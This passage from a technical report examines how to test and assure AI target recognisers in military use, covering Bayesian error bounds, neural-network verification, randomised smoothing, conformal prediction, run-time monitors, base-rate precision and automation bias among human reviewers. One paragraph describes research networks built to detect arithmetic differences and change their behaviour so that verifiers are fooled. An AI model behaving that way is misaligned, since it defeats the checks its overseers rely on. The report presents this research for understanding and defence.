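The rule of three ignores everything that testers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes it in the form of a prior, a probability distribution over the possible false-positive rates. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, in which a acts like a number of earlier errors and b like a number of earlier correct results. After n trials with x errors, it becomes

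Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they chose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the 95% bound fell to 0.11%. The rule of three would have required about 2,700 such patients for the same bound.

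An earlier version of a recogniser could serve as the old agent. If it had a false-positive rate of 0.15% in thorough field tests, it would be wasteful to treat a slightly modified version as completely unknown.

The bound then depends on the prior, especially when testing finds no errors. Statisticians sometimes use "noninformative" priors, which are meant to have little influence on the result. For the 167 patients, a uniform prior gives a bound of 1.8%, and the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives about 1.1%. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors of this family can bring the bound as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that testers should work out a realistic prior and report the full resulting distribution instead of a single bound.

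Littlewood and Strigini also prefer the Bayesian method, but they doubt that it can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. With a prior that represents ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore 50%. Likewise, if 30,000 test images produce no false positives, there is a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will produce at least one. Stronger conclusions need a stronger prior. To conclude from a failure-free test of only a thousand hours that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it before the test. The test then adds almost nothing, and the remaining dispute is over whether that belief was reasonable.

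A high benchmark score is poor support for the belief that a recogniser's false positives are rare, because the networks Shaya tested lost most of their accuracy in new scenes. Evidence from one theatre of war may also be a poor guide to another with different buildings, vehicles and decoys.

### After an update

All this evidence concerns one version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. To regain confidence, testers have to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network may be harder to assess than an ordinary fix, because it can change millions of parameters at once. Seif and colleagues list behaviour changes after training data updates among the main differences between testing machine learning and traditional systems. The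 Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

Suppose the old version passed 3,000 independent field trials, which supports an upper bound of 0.1% on its false-positive rate. The new version has passed 300. Its bound is 0.09% if the old trials count in full and 1% if they don't count at all. Giving each old trial a tenth of the weight of a new one makes the bound 0.5%, but testers have no measurement to justify that weight.

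Running the new version on the old recordings recovers much of the lost evidence at little cost, if the recordings weren't used for training. This method becomes less reliable over time, because each time developers see which images caused errors and adjust the network, the images become a little more like training data. Recordings also can't reproduce tests in which the software controlled the sensor, and they don't show camouflage that the opponent adopted later.

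### Which rates can testing establish?

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. The next table illustrates the scale with an invented test team that records 20 independent sites a day, all with ground truth.

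| Claim about the false-positive rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 sites a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% in one stated condition | 300 | 15 days |
| Below 0.1% in one stated condition | 3,000 | 5 months |
| Below 0.01% in one stated condition | 30,000 | 4 years |
| Below 1% in each of 600 combinations | 180,000 | 25 years |

A field trial can realistically support the first two claims. The third needs several teams or a large archive of independent recordings, and the model may change before the testing is finished. The fourth is practical only with a designed experiment or simulation, which adds assumptions. None of these methods can show a rate of one in a billion before the system enters service.

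More trials don't help with a decoy that an opponent has not yet built. The rule of three applies only to the conditions that testers sampled, and an opponent can look for others.

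## Can proofs, confidence scores or monitoring make up for missing tests?

Field trials can cover only some of the conditions a recogniser will meet in war. Developers have tried to fill the gap with mathematical proofs about the network, confidence scores that carry a guarantee, and software that monitors the recogniser while it runs. Each depends on an assumption that may not hold on a new battlefield or against an inventive opponent.

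### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification proves that a program has some property for every input in a stated set. For image recognisers, the property is usually local robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most ε never changes the label. If ε is two brightness steps in an 8-bit image (2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), a 128-by-128-pixel image chip has more than 10^11,000 permitted variants, too many to test one by one.

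A verifier calculates with ranges instead. Take a tiny invented network with one input pixel x and two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

The correct class leads the other class by h₁ − h₂. The pixel's value is 0.5 and may change by up to 0.2 in either direction, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.7. This puts h₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. With the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂, the lead is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the verifier can't yet rule out a wrong label.

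That combination is impossible, because h₁ is 0.3 only when x is 0.3, and h₂ is 0.4 only when x is 0.7. The verifier splits the range at 0.5 and recalculates the lead in each half. The lead is at least 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 in the lower half and at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the upper half. Both are positive, which proves that the label cannot change. Leading verifiers use tighter ranges than these and split repeatedly, a method called branch and bound. The number of pieces can double with every split, so on a large network the verifier may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

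*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen such tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The field is growing quickly. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven tools, on 16 sets of problems instead of 24.

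A success rate of 94% depends partly on which problems people submit. Many of the networks are small, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons and five inputs. The largest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 problems, some of which involve changing just one pixel.

One set of problems came from networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. The table shows results for three of the six networks, on 10,000 photographs each.

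| Photographs and permitted change | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training for a larger permitted change greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, as the two CIFAR-10 rows show. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out after a total of about 35 days of computing.

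The permitted changes are also small compared with sensor noise. Random noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, so with 16,384 pixels, a few will probably stray far from their true values. For all of them to stay within 2/255 in 95% of images, the noise would need a standard deviation below about 0.17% of the brightness range. Camera noise at dusk can easily exceed that. The proof does not cover this stronger noise, although the label may well stay the same under it.

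A more basic limit is that each proof concerns one image. Developers would like to prove that a network never labels a barn as a launcher, but nobody can define "barn" in terms of pixel values. The collision-avoidance network is easier because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state what it should do over whole regions of the sky. Some researchers get closer to this for images by attaching a second network that generates pictures from a few physical quantities. One such problem in the competition is to check whether a network correctly estimates the distance to a car in every picture generated from small ranges of those quantities. The proof holds only for generated pictures, which may differ from a real camera's. Another set of problems covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

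Whether a proof rules out false positives also depends on the exact wording of the property. The competition's object-detection problems count as proved if at least one box still identifies the original object after every permitted change. Such a proof rules out losing the object, but the detector could still report a second object that doesn't exist.

Finally, verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, and found 1 for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. They also hide counterexamples in some problems to catch tools that "prove" false statements. A long-term aim is to make every tool output a proof that another program can check.

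Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one on the drone. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different chips round in different orders. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident on a large scale, but a military buyer might worry that a dishonest supplier would build one that does it deliberately.

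### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks that are too large for most verifiers. The software makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than a radius R. In its simple form,

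R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, with its noisy copies forming a cloud around it. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "launcher" from everything else. If 90% of the cloud is on the launcher side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. Changing the image moves the whole cloud, and "launcher" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of labels that gives "launcher" the same share of the original cloud can lose the majority after a smaller change.

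In practice the software has to estimate p by counting. As *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes, it picks the most common label from a first batch of noisy copies, then uses a second batch to calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If the bound is one half or less, the software abstains.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. R is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. An opponent could concentrate a change of this size on one pixel, but spread evenly over a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, it is 0.64 / 128, or 0.005 per pixel, which is little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

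Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel has a total size of about 0.05 × 128, or 6.4. That is ten times too large for the certificate to cover, but the noise may be harmless. With the flat boundary described above, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That part has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the boundary is 0.64 away, so random noise would almost never change the label. Real boundaries may curve in ways that make noise more dangerous, so the label's stability under noise still needs a test.

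More computing can't increase the certified radius enough. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the maximum at around 4σ. To cover a change of 6.4, σ would need to be about 1.7, so the added noise would be larger than the image's whole brightness range.

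Adding more noise also makes the recogniser less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a noise level (σ) of 0.25. For a radius of 3 they needed a σ of 1, and the share fell to 12%. That increase in noise also reduced accuracy on unchanged images from 67% to 44%.

Smoothing can work much less well on radar images. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it on MSTAR chips of ten vehicles, using 100 noisy copies per chip. They measured accuracy but did not calculate certificates.

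| Added noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered chips | Accuracy after an attack of at most 0.005 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 28.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.02 | 20.0% | 20.6% |

The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the recogniser's error. Its total size is at most 0.005 × 128, or 0.64, so the certificate in the worked example would just cover it. But that certificate needs a σ of 0.5, and this recogniser was close to guessing at a σ of 0.02, probably in part because it had never trained on noisy chips. *Robust and Accurate* notes that large certified radii require a network trained to cope with the added noise, and Brignac and colleagues do not mention such training.

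With a σ of 0.002, accuracy is excellent but the certificate is almost worthless. Even if all 100,000 copies were classified the same way, the radius would be under 0.008, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in each of three pixels.

Brignac and colleagues propose replacing the noise with a generative model that redraws the vehicle from random viewing angles, then taking a vote over the redrawn images. With ten images, accuracy was 94.7% without an attack and 94.2% under the same attack. These are good results, but the method provides no certificate, and the attacker did not know about the defence. The generator might also redraw an unfamiliar tractor as one of the vehicles it has learned, and the vote would then produce a false positive that ten images appear to confirm.

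Certifying images is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) gives the original method's running time as over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 photographs, or nearly two minutes each. SAIP's radar was meant to cover 2.3 km² a second, and about one false object per square kilometre reached its classifier. Certifying these objects as they arrived would keep about 250 processors busy at that speed, although small radar images should take less time than photographs. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, which avoids most of this work.

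The certificates can also be wrong, since they depend on random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that researchers usually keep the error rate below 0.1%, but argues that this is still too high where security requires an absolute guarantee. It instead uses a network whose design limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. If the top label leads by more than the scores can move, the label is safe, and no sampling is needed. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters.

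All these certificates assume that the change to the image is small when added up over the pixels. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees or throwing a net over it can change hundreds of pixels greatly. Some larger changes can be certified if a single number describes them. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) does this for gamma correction, which brightens or darkens a whole image. Speckle multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a different random factor, so no single number describes it and the method does not carry over directly.

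### A wrong label can have a certificate

Suppose a barn looks so much like a launcher that the recogniser labels 90% of the noisy copies of its image "launcher". With a σ of 0.5, this false positive gets a certified radius of 0.64, the same as a real launcher with the same percentage would get. The certificate makes the error harder to notice, because small changes in the image will not change the wrong label.

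Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this argument about certified robustness in general in *Position*. Montague works at DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. The paper describes a classifier that ignores its input and gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. Every image gets a certificate, although the classifier is useless. With a σ of 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.34.

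An image that an opponent has altered can also receive a certificate. If the altered image is far enough inside the region for the wrong label, the radius measures the distance to a different label, which may be the correct one. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can use them to rule out changes that are sure to fail and search elsewhere.

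Published results avoid part of the problem by reporting certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is both stable and correct. Calculating it requires ground truth, which testers have on a test range because they know that the object is a barn. An operator working over enemy territory sees only a label and a radius, and can't tell from them whether the label is correct.

### Confidence scores with a guarantee

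Many recognisers attach a probability to each label. The probabilities are calibrated if about 90% of the labels given a 90% probability are correct. If only 70% are correct, the recogniser is overconfident.

A common remedy for miscalibrated confidence scores is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. Raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for tank become 94%, 5% and 2% when T is 1, but 74%, 16% and 10% when T is 2. The top label stays the same, so calibration does not correct any mistakes. It helps an operator decide which labels to trust, as long as new images resemble the ones used to choose T.

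Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee by returning a set of labels, such as "launcher or truck", instead of a single one. The developers take n labelled chips that the network has not trained on. For each chip they calculate a score A, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high A means that the network did badly. When a new chip arrives, the software tries each possible label y in turn. It calculates A(y) as if y were correct and compares it with the n earlier scores. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the formula:

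p(y) = (1 + number of earlier chips with A ≥ A(y)) / (n + 1)

The set contains every label for which p(y) is greater than α, the permitted error rate.

With 99 calibration chips and an α of 10%, a label stays in the set if at least ten of those chips had a score at least as high as A(y). If the tenth-highest score was 0.8, every label with a probability of at least 20% stays in the set. A new chip that the network rates 55% launcher, 30% truck and 15% tank therefore gets the set "launcher or truck".

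The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. This holds because the new chip's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing among the ten worst. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets then become large and unhelpful.

The method can also limit false positives directly. Developers could run the recogniser on 999 objects that are not launchers and set the threshold at the highest launcher score among them. The chance that the next non-launcher from the same source scores above the threshold is at most one in 1,000. That figure is an average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn, so the rate for their particular threshold may be higher.

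Conformal prediction still needs many calibration examples when the target error rate is very low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that with too few examples, the method returns every possible label. Coverage of 99% needs at least 99 examples, and coverage of 99.99% needs at least 9,999, so the data requirement is similar to that of testing.

#### Rare classes

The coverage guarantee is an average over all classes. Suppose 1,000 image chips show 950 trucks and 50 launchers, and the prediction sets contain the correct label for 890 of the trucks but only 10 of the launchers. Overall coverage is the specified 90%, but coverage for launchers is only 20%.

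Developers can fix this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough examples of each. For 99% coverage of launchers, they would need at least 99 independent launcher images. They are likely to have the fewest images of an opponent's newest launcher.

#### When the data change

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that the calibration chips and the new chip are equally likely to appear in any order. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that this is a weaker condition than independence. It is still hard to meet in war. If the calibration chips come from a test range in summer and the new chip comes from a snow-covered town, they are not exchangeable, so the guarantee does not apply.

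The hypothetical recogniser from the section on noise let through twelve times as many non-targets when noise doubled the spread of its scores. A conformal threshold would fail in the same way, because it is also set using scores recorded before the noise increased. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024), which applies the method to remote-sensing images, states that the prediction sets keep their coverage as long as the data are exchangeable.

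The guarantee also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) used the method to enlarge the boxes that a detector drew around signals. The box fully enclosed the signal in 11% of cases before the correction and 92% afterwards, against a target of 90%. These figures include only signals that the detector found.

Combining several looks at a scene creates another difficulty. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) describes a vehicle that narrows down a list of candidate targets as it moves. At any fixed moment, the conformal set contains the true target with the stated probability. But if the vehicle permanently drops every candidate that an earlier set left out, the guarantee no longer applies, because one early mistake rules out the true target.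 With ten independent looks at 95% coverage each, the true target would survive all ten only 60% of the time. Raising coverage to 99.5% per look would restore 95% overall, but would require larger sets and at least 199 calibration examples.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A natural safeguard against unfamiliar data is to check whether new inputs resemble the training data. A detector might compare the network's internal features for an image chip with those for the training images, and flag the chip if the distance exceeds a threshold. Shaya proposes a simpler version that checks the viewing angle, which the radar operator already knows.

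The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes how to build such checks into a system, an approach called run-time assurance. A monitor examines each input and output while the system is running. It may check whether either lies outside the range covered in development, and whether a very small change to the input would alter the answer. If these checks suggest the network is unreliable, the monitor switches to a simpler and more dependable alternative.

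This design suits a flight controller, which can fall back on flying straight and level. A recogniser has no equally safe fallback. It can abstain, pass the image to an analyst or use an older method such as matching against stored images, which may also fail on an unfamiliar vehicle. Abstaining prevents a false positive, but it is dangerous when the object is a launcher preparing to fire.

Monitors make two kinds of error, just as recognisers do. They miss some unfamiliar objects and flag some familiar ones. Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, none of them launchers. It wrongly reports 1% of familiar objects and half of unfamiliar ones as launchers. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects, and the system sets aside everything the monitor flags.

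| Unfamiliar objects among the 1,000 | Share of them that the monitor catches | False launcher reports | Objects set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No monitor | 59 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 34 | 95 |
| 100 | 90% | 14 | 135 |
| 500 | No monitor | 255 | 0 |
| 500 | 90% | 30 | 475 |

A good monitor removes most of the false reports in this example. But when the battlefield changes and half the objects are unfamiliar, it sets aside almost half of everything the sensor finds. Analysts would then have the most work when the recogniser was least useful. The example also assumes that unfamiliar objects that slip past the monitor are no more likely to fool the recogniser than those it catches. This is optimistic, because an object that closely resembles a launcher may both slip past the monitor and fool the recogniser.

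These error rates are hard to measure because testers can only test the monitor on unfamiliar objects they have thought of. A monitor that catches 90% of civilian tractors might catch far fewer of some new decoy. Noise affects the monitor as well as the recogniser, as it did the detector of altered images in *A Few Large Shifts*.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that run-time assurance adds new ways to fail. Testers have to check that the monitor recognises in real time when the network is unreliable, that the system switches to the alternative quickly enough, and that the parts do not interact badly. They also have to show that the alternative works when the monitor invokes it. Those are the hard cases, so testing it on ordinary images would be misleading. If the alternative is a person, the test also has to cover fatigue, attention and response time.

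Monitors can also look for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the system's performance, usually by comparing recent inputs with the data used in development. Averaging many scores makes small shifts easier to detect. If non-target scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 stands out. A single decoy would not change the average noticeably. A change in the inputs also does not necessarily mean more errors. Fresh snow might trigger an alarm while the recogniser continues to work well, and checking whether it does requires ground truth.

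### Which tests are still missing?

None of the four methods increases the number of sites tested. Suppose a recogniser makes no errors at 300 independent sites, and a verifier then proves that small changes to the images would not alter any of those results. The proofs cover an enormous number of images, but the upper bound on the false-positive rate at new sites is still 1%, because only 300 sites were tested.

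| Gap in the tests | Method that narrows it | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a tested image | Formal verification or randomised smoothing | Whether the original label is correct |
| Stronger sensor noise | Training with noise and voting over noisy copies, usually without a certificate | Error rates with the real sensor at that noise level |
| More objects from the tested conditions | Conformal prediction | Coverage of rare classes and of objects the detector misses |
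| New scenes, angles or vehicles | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, with abstention | How many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses |
| A decoy whose image matches a real launcher | None of the four | Information from another sensor or source |

These methods are most useful alongside tests. Conformal prediction and monitoring are probably the most practical for a fielded recogniser, since they work with large networks and need little extra computing. Both may refer an uncertain label to an analyst, so their value depends on whether the analyst has the time and information to give a better answer.

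## When the system reports a target, how likely is it to be right?

The system's precision is the probability that a reported launcher is really there. It depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all objects examined that are targets.

Suppose a sensor examines 1,000,000 objects, of which 1,000 are launchers. The system has a detection probability of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the earlier test on 1,000 image chips. It reports 900 of the launchers. It also reports 1% of the 999,000 other objects, which adds 9,990 false reports. Only 900 of its 10,890 reports are correct, so its precision is 8.3%.

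For a base rate b, a detection probability d and a false-positive rate f,

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b·d is the share of objects that are targets and produce a report, and (1 − b)·f is the share that are not targets but produce one. Throughout the table, d is 90% and f is 1%.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
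| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The chip test gave a precision of 91% because one chip in ten showed a launcher. A contractor who tested the same software on equal numbers of launchers and other objects could truthfully report 99%.

Detecting every launcher would raise precision only to 9.1% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. To reach 90%, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, and confirming that rate would take 30,000 independent trials without a false positive.

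The base rate also changes during a war. If air strikes destroy half of the 1,000 launchers, precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%, although the software is the same. Intelligence that narrows the search raises precision. In an area where one object in 100 is a launcher, nearly half of the reports would be correct.

A bill by US senator Elissa Slotkin would require AI systems for the use of force to have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A system with the same false-positive rate as an operator would still produce a thousand times as many false reports if it examined a thousand times as many objects.

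### Adding a second check

The effect of further checks is easier to follow in odds. Before any report, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 999. A report multiplies the odds by d/f, here 90, to about 1 to 11. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 8 to 1.

The second check confirms 810 of the 900 detected launchers and about 100 of the 9,990 false reports, so precision rises from 8.3% to 89%. But the number of missed launchers also rises, from 100 to 190.

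Real checks are seldom independent. If speckle makes a patch of field look like a vehicle, the same speckle is there when an analyst opens the same image. With a correlation of ρ between the two checks, the chance that the second one repeats a false report is

f + ρ · (1 − f)

Replacing f with d gives the chance that it confirms a launcher.

| Correlation | Launchers confirmed | False reports confirmed | Precision |
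|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 819 | 1,089 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 5,045 | 14% |
| 1 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between errors halves precision. Independent errors rarely coincide, so even a slight tendency to err on the same objects multiplies the number of shared errors.

The software's label can also cause the analyst to repeat the software's errors. An analyst who reads "launcher" above an ambiguous shape may look for features of a launcher and find them, even in a sharp new image. A check is independent only if its errors have different causes. A thermal image, a view from another angle or an intercepted radio signal could show that an object that looked like a launcher on radar is a barn.

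Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a July 2026 House bill would, for its first five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. How much this would help depends on which sources count. An intercepted signal might be almost independent of the radar image, unlike an analyst's reading of that image.

### Counting a force

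An analyst who estimates the size of a force can tolerate some false reports, because the total matters more than any single object. But the analyst has to correct for them.

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At the same error rates, the system correctly reports 90 launchers and mistakes 99 other vehicles for launchers. Counting all 189 reports as launchers would give nearly twice the true number.

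If N is the number of vehicles and T the number of launchers, the expected number of reports is

R = T·d + (N − T)·f

Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (R − N·f) / (d − f)

The analyst subtracts the number of false reports expected if no vehicle were a launcher from the total number of reports, then divides by the difference between the two rates. Here, that gives (189 − 100) / 0.89, or 100 launchers.

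The correction works only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 3%, the system produces 387 reports, and an analyst who assumes 1% will estimate about 322 launchers. The last column of the table shows the estimate when the analyst counts only vehicles that an independent second check confirms, assuming that check has the same unexpected error rate.

| True false-positive rate | Reports | Estimate assuming 1% | Estimate after an independent second check |
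|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 44 | 99 |
| 1% | 189 | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 288 | 211 | 104 |
| 3% | 387 | 322 | 110 |

Each percentage point of error in the assumed rate shifts the single-check estimate by about 111 launchers, which is more than the whole force. Ordinary testing does not determine the rate precisely enough. The chip test left a range of about 0.5% to 1.7%. For the 189 reports, the estimate is 155 launchers at the lower rate and 22 at the higher.

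Errors in the detection probability matter less. If the true figure were 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would fall from 100 to 78.

A change in the weather could therefore look like a change in the opponent's forces. In the invented recogniser from the section on noise, about 25% more noise raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. An analyst who saw the reports rise from 189 to 387 in a hazy week might conclude that launchers were arriving.

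Maps of uncorrected reports can also mislead, because false reports are most common where traffic is heaviest. A busy district with 5,000 civilian vehicles and no launchers would produce 50 reports, about as many as a quiet district with 500 vehicles, 50 of them launchers. Applying the correction to each district separately gives estimates of 0 and 50 launchers, provided the rates are right and the same in both places.

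An analyst who doubts the assumed false-positive rate can check a random sample of reports against another source that shows what was really there. If 12 of 50 reports are correct, then about 93 of the 387 are probably correct. Dividing by the detection probability of 90% gives an estimate of 103 launchers. With a sample this small, the estimate could easily be off by 50, but it doesn't depend on an assumed false-positive rate.

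### Do people supply the independent check?

Armed forces usually rely on people for the second check, but a reviewer who repeats the software's mistakes adds little. Automation bias makes this a risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and notes that it can persist even when other information contradicts the system.

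Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, some of which were partly or fully hidden. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more.

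Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the researchers' statistical model gave these rates of switching to a wrong answer that the AI suggested:

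| Group | Rate of following wrong AI advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |
| Comparable members of the public | 18.2% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. In the experiment, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public sample came from nine countries.

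These rates count only people who changed their answer. They leave out people whose wrong first answer the AI confirmed, who would also approve a false report in target review. Such cases were probably common, because during practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, little better than guessing.

As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers who are right 77% of the time, for launchers and other objects alike, check the 10,890 reports without seeing the software's label. They would confirm 693 launchers and about 2,300 false reports. Even if their errors were fully independent, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 23%. In this example, the reviewers' own mistakes would let through more false reports than deferring to the software 8.3% of the time would. Reviewers therefore need to be good at the task as well as free of automation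 bias.

The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. The "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the testing resembled the task. An operator who hears that a recogniser scored 99% on MSTAR could be reassured with as little reason as the cadets were.

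People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of trials for both groups, but this figure may be far too high. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the 524 expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice. If they did include them all, many of the "rejections" were by cadets who were already right, agreed with the AI and kept their answer.

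Aversion to automation can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected the ship's correct identification of an airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

A more accurate system may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-relied more often on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. This could be a problem when the base rate changes. Reviewers who trained on images where the software's precision was 91% would learn that its target reports are nearly always right, and might keep trusting them in a search where only 8% are right.

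### The pace of review

Reviewers also need time to consult another source. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the US military's Maven Smart System targeting software went from handling about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained large language models. She described an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the software had flagged each target.

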